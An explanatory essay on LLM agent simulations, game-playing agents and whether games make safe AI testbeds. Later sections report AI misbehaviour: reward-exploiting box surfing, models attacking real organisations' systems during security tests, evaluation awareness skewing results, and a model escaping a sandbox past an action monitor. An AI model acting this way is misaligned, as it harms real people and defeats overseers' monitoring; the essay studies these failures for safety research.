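Newer studies have run longer. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns in parallel for 15 days. The towns had the same rules and roles, such as engineer and conflict mediator, but the agents used different language models. Agents had more than 120 tools, could make laws with 70% of the vote, and lost abilities if they did not maintain their resources. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarizes what happened to the ten agents in each of four towns.

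| Model | Agents left | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | All ten were lost within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | All ten were lost, with little violence |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Conflict and destruction of property towards the end |
| Mixed models | 3 | Seven were lost |

The fifth town used Claude Sonnet 4.6. By elimination, it was probably the one that Akkil and colleagues describe as having stable, deliberative government.

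Each town ran only once, so the table can't reliably rank the models. If every town had a 40% chance of losing all its agents, whichever model it used, there would still be a 91% chance that some of the five towns would die out and others survive. Akkil and colleagues also report that agents with the same model behaved differently in the mixed town, and conclude that safety testing should cover whole groups of agents and their surroundings. The conclusion is sensible, but one mixed town is weak evidence for it.

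*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with ten runs of the same world, totaling about 700 hours. The world was a set of simulated social media platforms rather than a game, and its 50 agents had fixed personalities and could contact anyone they liked. In all ten runs, the agents first talked widely and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Of 37 measures of the worlds, 32 were stable across runs.

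Some of the same pairs formed in several of the ten worlds, but a few would do so by chance. Fifty agents make 1,225 possible pairs, so if 40 random pairs lasted in each world, about four would appear in three or more worlds. Two very sociable agents would also pair up often without any special affinity, so the researchers added a second comparison that kept each agent's number of lasting partners but shuffled who they were. The real pairs recurred more often than either comparison predicted. With other models or sets of personalities, however, they did not recur more often than the second comparison predicted, so even a result from ten runs may hold for only one setup.

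Researchers can also find causes by changing the agents themselves. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a persistent world in which they can remove agents' personality traits and see how social organization changes.

### A World of Warcraft server with 1,800 bots

In June 2026, a Reddit user called Mr-Nilsson_85 presented a private World of Warcraft server with 1,800 bots. Private servers are unofficial copies of the game that fans run without Blizzard's permission. PlayGround.ru's *Энтузиаст запустил приватный сервер World of Warcraft с 1800 ботами* calls the server a working prototype. Its maker, who said he was neither a programmer nor a server administrator, built it as a hobby from a ready-made server package and used AI to guide him through the configuration.

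Piwoński (2026) reports in *Ten serwer World of Warcraft wymknął się wszelkim schematom* that the bots completed quests, gained levels, formed groups and explored. The package included Playerbots, a scripted system that handles this kind of play. The maker connected it to the Chinese language model DeepSeek, which let the bots chat with players and with each other. Piwoński contrasts the bots with characters that follow simple scripts, but the difference he describes is in their conversation. PlayGround.ru makes a stronger claim in its full headline, that DeepSeek controls the bots.

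This division probably explains how a hobbyist could run more bots than Altera, reportedly without slowing down his computer. Scripted movement takes little computing power, and DeepSeek's servers could handle the language. We therefore can't infer much about the social abilities of LLM agents from the number 1,800. The project also has no published logs or comparison, so if these bots appeared to form a friendship, we couldn't tell whether it affected anything they did.

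### Who was speaking on Moltbook

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents appeared to claim consciousness, threaten humanity and found a religion called Crustafarianism. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to try to determine how much of the agents' behaviour people had directed. Moltbook is not a game, but the same question applies to agents in games.

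The agents ran on a system called OpenClaw, which woke them at set intervals, usually every four hours or more, to visit the site. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person who tells it to post will do so at odd times. This reverses the logic used against farming bots, whose regular timing gave them away among humans. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their average:

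$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Gaps between posts of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.16. Gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12, 0.1 and 7.6 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.23. Li treated accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the first group and 54.8% in the second.

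These percentages are rough. If an agent wakes regularly and posts with probability $p$ each time, its CoV will be $\sqrt{1-p}$, so it must post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous. An agent that posts on one visit in five has a CoV of 0.89, even if nobody interferes. Regular timing doesn't prove independence, since a person can choose what an agent posts without changing its schedule. The accounts Li classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, although an agent that visits every four hours makes only six visits a day.

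Li's main check used a shutdown that followed a security breach. When the site came back, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that people were running the irregular accounts. But owners had to reconnect every agent, including the regular ones, so the result may mainly show which owners were paying attention. The shutdown may also have distorted the scores. An agent that otherwise posted every four hours would look human-influenced if the calculation included that gap, because thirty gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours give a coefficient of variation of 1.34. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are almost 68 hours apart.

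A second timing pattern is stronger evidence. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of those Li had collected at that stage, and nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds. Independent agents are very unlikely to do that by chance, so the accounts almost certainly shared a script or an operator. If each comment were treated as the view of a separate agent, about a third of those views would come from these four accounts.

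Li also traced six themes that made Moltbook famous and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts. Agents' habit of writing about "my human" had a simpler explanation, because Moltbook's instructions included the suggestion to share "something you helped your human with today". Six first posts, classified with such a rough measure, are too little evidence to establish who originated the themes. But the security breach had shown that people could post as any agent, so the themes shouldn't be attributed to the agents without further evidence.

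### A checklist for claims of emergent behaviour

The table turns the problems in these cases into six questions and applies them to Project Sid.

| Question | Jobs | Taxes | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the designers supply? | The goal, the nearby resources and an instruction to keep subgoals | The first tax rate, the influencers' preferred rates and the voting procedure | The faith and 20 agents eager to spread it |
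| Did people direct agents during the run? | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| What is left for interaction to explain? | Which agent did which job | How the influencers' views won the vote | Who repeated the words, and where |
| Does it disappear when agents can't influence one another? | Yes, roles became similar and unstable | Largely, payments no longer followed the influencers | Not tested |
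| How many runs were there? | Three per condition | Four per condition and type of influencer | One |
| Could the measure find it where it doesn't exist? | Possibly, but agents' actions supported the roles | Unlikely, it is the share of possessions paid | Easily, since a refusal counts as a conversion |

The experiments on jobs and taxes support the narrower claims in the third row reasonably well. Agents divided up work the prompt had outlined, and a few changed a law through a procedure the researchers provided. Neither experiment shows agents inventing professions or government. The religion experiment lacks adequate controls, repetition and measurement, so it is best treated as an observation to follow up.

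The evidence on jobs also doesn't isolate the effect of information about other agents. Removing the social module takes away that information, but also text that differs from one agent to the next, and any varied text might lead identical agents to choose different jobs. A better control would keep the module and feed it summaries from a different village. If roles still formed, the agents would not have been responding to their neighbours.

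To test how the religion spreads, researchers could run several worlds with priests and several without, and count only agents who say they believe or who change their behavior. They could also replace Pastafarianism with an invented faith. GPT-4o can already describe Pastafarian beliefs, so an agent can talk convincingly about the Spaghetti Monster after hearing its name once. Agents could learn the details of an invented faith only from other agents, so researchers could trace each belief back to the conversation where an agent learned it.

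## Game agents from AI laboratories and the limits of games as safe tests

In 2019, years before researchers put language-model agents in Minecraft villages, OpenAI and DeepMind each let ordinary players compete against an agent that had already beaten professionals. Google DeepMind now trains agents in commercial games, partly because it hopes their skills will be useful elsewhere. It is less clear whether a game can show that an agent is safe. A safe testbed has to contain the agent and resemble the setting that matters, and the agent has to behave there as it would anywhere else.

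### OpenAI Five's open event

Dota 2 is a battle game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five controlled a whole team, using a copy of the same neural network for each hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that it learned from *self-play*, meaning games against itself. It played its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the rest. On 13 April 2019, after ten months of training, it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none.

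The agent played a reduced version of the game. It could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes, and programmers had written the rules for what it bought. It also received the state of the game as data, so it immediately had information that a person has to click around the map to see.

Beating one team, however good, shows only that an agent can handle what that team tried. So five days later, OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to anyone who registered. It said it did not know how far clever strategies could exploit the agent, and invited players to "help us find out". The event, called Arena, lasted four days, and everyone who entered knew the agent was an AI.

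OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Those games include 3,140 that people abandoned, some before play had started. Of the games that ended normally, it won 4,075 (99.0%) and lost 42. According to GamesBeat, it took people 459 games to win one.

The 42 losses were unevenly spread. One team won ten games in a row, and 28 others shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 teams won only once. ONE Esports reported that the team with ten wins used split-pushing, which means attacking different parts of the map at the same time. OpenAI had switched off the agent's learning, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out, so a tactic that worked once could keep working.

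The agent's style, as Berner and colleagues describe it, may explain why this tactic worked. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, and early versions fell behind when the other side avoided them, which split-pushing is a way to do. Copies of an agent that favors group battles would rarely give one another much practice against it. Nobody tested this explanation, but self-play could easily miss a weakness of this kind, because the opponent shares the learner's habits.

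OpenAI used more self-play to train a stronger agent, Rerun, which won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. That result measures how much better Rerun was, but it doesn't identify a tactic that people could use or show that Rerun would have resisted split-pushing.

People also played 35,466 games alongside copies of the agent, almost five times as many as they played against it, according to the totals in Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). OpenAI had not trained the agent to play with human teammates and said it was "very surprised" by how well this worked.

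### AlphaStar's anonymous matches

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. DeepMind's agent AlphaStar learned it from recordings of human games and from self-play. It beat two professionals in laboratory matches in December 2018, but according to Scientific American, critics objected that it was faster and more precise than any person. The following month, MaNa, one of the two professionals, beat a version with a more restricted view of the map. He won by exploiting what AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* calls the agent's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly.

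DeepMind then limited how quickly AlphaStar could act, in consultation with professional players, and entered it on the European *ladder*, the game's ranked competition. Blizzard Entertainment's notice to players, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, set out the terms.

| | OpenAI Five in Arena | AlphaStar on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| How people agreed to play | They registered for the event | They clicked an opt-in button and could opt out at any time |
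| What they knew during a match | Their opponent was the agent | Their opponent might be the agent |
| What was at stake | A place on a separate public leaderboard | Their normal rating |
| Competitive games | 7,257 | "A small number", which the notice did not specify |
| Learning during the trial | Switched off | None from these games |
| Result | Won 99.4% | Reached Grandmaster, the highest league |

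Anonymity helped DeepMind measure how AlphaStar did against people's usual strategies. Players who recognised it might have tried something odd, as some did with an early version of Cicero. But anonymity also gave players little chance to study AlphaStar and return with a better idea after losing. Its rank is therefore good evidence of how it performed against opponents who didn't know its habits, but weak evidence of how long it would have kept that rank if they had. OpenAI's event was a better test of whether players could learn to beat the agent and a worse test of how it did against their usual strategies, because they knew their opponent and could try the same trick again.

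AlphaStar's terms were also fairer to opponents than Cicero's. Its opponents had agreed to play a disguised agent and risk their rating, while Cicero's had only a general notice that the website took part in AI research. But relying on volunteers made AlphaStar's sample less representative, because people who volunteer to play an AI may differ from those who don't.

### A cheaper agent on Generals.io

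Generals.io is a browser game in which players spread across a grid and try to capture the opponent's base. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) describes an agent that first imitated strong human players and then improved through 36 hours of self-play on a single graphics processor. It played 4,700 games against people under the names Average Joe and zero v3. The game allows bots, but opponents were unlikely to guess from the name "Average Joe" that they were playing one.

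The paper ranks the agent among the top 25 players, or the top 0.003%. That percentage would require a leaderboard of more than 800,000 players, but the game has only several thousand players a week. Among 5,000 active players, the top 25 would be the top 0.5%. The agent was very good, but it won only about 10% of its games against the five best humans.

Plain self-play had again produced an agent with a recognisable weakness. It concentrated on gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players who defended well could hold it off. Straka and Schmid corrected this with reward shaping, which was also used for the Rocket League bot Lucy-SKG. They added a bonus for holding more land, troops and castles than the opponent. The new version beat the old one in 71.9% of games, and training against several earlier versions at once improved it further.

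In both Dota 2 and Generals.io, self-play made an agent strong in the situations that its own copies created, but human opponents created different ones. The variety and persistence of those opponents probably mattered more than their number, since most of the 3,193 teams in Arena found no weakness in the agent.

### Box surfing and other exploits

Some agents find weaknesses in the game itself. For *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Neither side earned anything for touching the objects.

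After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Within 10 million more, the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first.

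Surfing worked because agents in the simulation could push themselves along without touching the ground, and any box they gripped moved with them. The researchers had written that rule but had not foreseen that it would allow surfing. The same stages appeared in three independent training runs, which makes this much better evidence of emergent behaviour than the spread of a religion through Project Sid, which was seen in a single run.

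*AgentGarten* revisited the experiment in October 2026 with agents that had general knowledge from earlier training and saw the world through generated images. They reached strategies similar to those of the 2019 agents. However, their training data may have included descriptions of the original experiment, so they could be reproducing some of these strategies rather than inventing them.

Box surfing is useless outside the game, because real boxes don't move when someone on top pulls at them, but the tendency behind it is more general. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, whether or not the designer would approve, so an agent that practises for long enough is likely to find places where the rules and the designer's intentions differ. Hide-and-seek gives little idea of where those places will be in another setting, and its own designers failed to predict the ones in the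 game.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that something similar happened with a language model in a security test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the testers' own systems. It did no damage but set off a security alert. An exploit that is harmless in a simulation may be a break-in on a working computer network.

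The useful skills from hide-and-seek transferred less well. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same kind of world. The agents did slightly better on three of them than agents that started from scratch or had trained by exploring. They did slightly worse at counting hidden objects than the agents that had trained by exploring. They were also slightly slower to learn to build a shelter than agents starting from scratch, although hiders had been building shelters for millions of games.

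### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 is Google DeepMind's attempt at an agent whose skills do carry over. The developers started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model, and trained it mostly on recordings of people playing (SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025). They mixed in Gemini's ordinary training data to preserve its ability to reason and talk. The agent writes its actions as text, which conventional code turns into key presses and mouse movements. Unlike OpenAI Five, which received the state of the game as data, SIMA 2 has to infer it from the picture on the screen.

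The developers trained it on seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Satisfactory and Valheim, and on three research environments. They then tested it in two games it had not trained on, ASKA, in which players build a Viking village, and Minecraft. The Minecraft test had 50 tasks, each started from 15 different configurations. They report that it generalised robustly to new environments and that, across their games as a whole, the gap with human players was substantially smaller.

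ASKA is a better test than Minecraft, because it first went on sale in June 2024 and Gemini's training data probably contained far less about it. But ASKA involves gathering resources, crafting and fighting, much like the training games, and one of those, Valheim, is also about Viking survival. The developers also tried SIMA 2 in less familiar settings, including photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3, but assessed those only qualitatively. The results are good evidence that skills transfer between similar games, but much weaker evidence that the same abilities could be used in robots, which is the developers' longer-term aim.

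SIMA 2 can also practise in a new world without human recordings. One Gemini model sets it tasks, and another scores its attempts. This makes training cheaper, but the hide-and-seek example suggests that an agent trained on a model's scores may learn to get high scores without completing the task.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind also listed the makers of Eco and Teardown among its partners. Its most ambitious project is in EVE Online, where Moufarek and Bolton want to study learning, memory and planning over weeks, months or even years. They described plans but gave no results. Google DeepMind is also investing an undisclosed amount in the game's studio, Fenris Creations, according to heise online's *"Eve Online": Google DeepMind to use Sci-Fi game as research environment*. Both companies therefore have a financial interest in the project's success.

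Hilmar Pétursson, who runs Fenris Creations, said the project would help people understand how humans and AI can coexist "before we have to contend with the same questions in real life". This claim about EVE Online as a testbed depends on the three conditions below.

### Isolation

An isolated agent cannot affect anything outside the test. OpenAI Five was nearly isolated by design because it could only choose among the game's own commands. SIMA 2 sends key presses and mouse clicks, which can operate almost any program, so its developers have to control what else is on the machine. The agents that beat Minecraft wrote and ran thousands of programs, and such agents need even stronger containment. Containment can also fail inside a game, as it did when Corrupted Blood spread beyond Zul'Gurub.

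The most serious failures so far occurred in security tests, not games. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its Claude models were told to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They were also told that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

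In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic initially thought that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated. To test this, researchers restarted the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, from several points and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but it continued in most of the reruns.

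The prompts in these tests requested attacks, the usual safeguards were off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent in a game would do anything similar. But they show that developers still need to disconnect an agent from real systems even if they tell it that nothing around it is real. Telling it this may even increase the risk, if the agent uses it to dismiss signs of harm.

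In a separate test, AISI deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet. The model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest security tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and redesigning the tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A laboratory that connects a general agent to a live game server would need much the same precautions.

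### Similarity

A finding in a game is more likely to hold elsewhere if the stakes, rules and penalties are similar, but they usually aren't. OpenAI Five used its resources more freely than people do and was very good at judging when a badly wounded hero should attack anyway. This makes sense in Dota 2, where dead heroes come back to life, but taking similar risks with patients' lives in an ambulance service would be dangerous. Games also have exact rules for who wins, whereas a person who asks an agent to "sort out" their finances has many wishes they never state. Some games also allow conduct that would be wrong elsewhere, such as lying in Diplomacy.

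Penalties can change whether breaking a rule is worthwhile. Suppose that breaking a rule in a game gains an agent 5 points, with a 10% chance of being caught and losing 20. The expected penalty is 2 points, less than the gain, so the agent does better by cheating. If the penalty at work is 200 and the other numbers are the same, the expected penalty is 20 points and the agent does better by following the rule. An agent that works this out each time would cheat only in the game, while one that has simply learned to cheat would do it in both places. Researchers who watched only the game could not tell the two apart unless they varied the penalty.

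EVE Online has markets and lasting alliances, which make it more like the outside world than most games. But much of that similarity comes from its players, who are absent from the offline copy where Google DeepMind is starting. Adding players makes the test more realistic but less isolated, because an agent that cheats a trader would be cheating a real person. The plan to add people in stages, first in the related game EVE Frontier, is a sensible way to manage this trade-off, but researchers can learn the least about how agents treat people from the offline stage, which is the safest.

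### Unchanged behaviour

The third condition is that the agent behaves in the test as it would outside it. OpenAI Five met this condition because it had no representation of anything beyond Dota 2. Language models may not meet it, because they are trained on text about AI testing and often consider whether they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this *evaluation awareness* and uses *evaluation invariance* for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model believes it is being tested.

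Awareness of being tested is now common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without changing what it does. Anthropic used a stricter measure, looking inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from its own automated audit, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

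There is some evidence about the direction. In experiments that Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described, reducing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and increasing it had the opposite effect. If current models react in the same way, tests make them look safer than they are. The size of the error depends on how often the model suspects a test:

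$$r = s\,b_1 + (1-s)\,b_0$$

Here $r$ is the observed rate of bad behaviour, $s$ is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, and $b_1$ and $b_0$ are the rates of bad behaviour with and without that suspicion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that $b_1$ is 1% and $b_0$ is 10%. If the model suspects a test 96% of the time, researchers will observe bad behaviour in 1.4% of cases. If it suspects a test only 10% of the time in ordinary use, the rate there will be 9.1%.

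Researchers often read a model's written reasoning to detect whether it suspects a test, but this is becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. ifeng also reports that recent models were better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to. A model may therefore notice that it is being tested even if its written reasoning never mentions a test.

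AISI also asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

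The problem is slightly different in a game, because a language model usually knows that it is playing one. It may reasonably do things to a game character that it would never do to a person. Researchers need to know whether it would also treat real people as characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this in replicas of the AISI test. Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

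Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. The same approach suits games if the behaviour breaks the game's rules or the agent's instructions. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because a model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well.

### What games do well

Games remain attractive for testing because they can be repeated many times quickly. Arena produced 7,257 competitive games in four days. A failure that never occurs in 43 runs could still have a true rate of almost 7%. If it never occurs in 7,257 games, the upper limit on that rate is about 0.04%, although games against the same teams are not fully independent.

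The server can also record every move, so DeepMind could promise to publish AlphaStar's replays with its results. Such records still need careful searching. Anthropic found three of its four incidents through a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed. It later searched about 481 million transcripts. A game's records are easier to search for rule-breaking than those of a model's open-ended work on the internet, because the game has a limited set of actions and the operator knows which ones are forbidden.

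Most damage in a game is reversible, because an operator can restore a rating, return stolen items or cancel a match. But the operator cannot give people back the hours they spent or undo a friendship that turned out to be with a program. The advantage of reversibility is therefore greatest in short competitive games and smallest in worlds where people have played for years.

The best reason to use games may be their players, many of whom will look for weaknesses just to say they found one. Google DeepMind and Fenris Creations could use this in EVE Frontier by combining the two 2019 designs. They could first run the agents anonymously among players who had opted in, to see how people and agents normally treat each other, and then label the agents and offer a prize to anyone who got one to break a rule.
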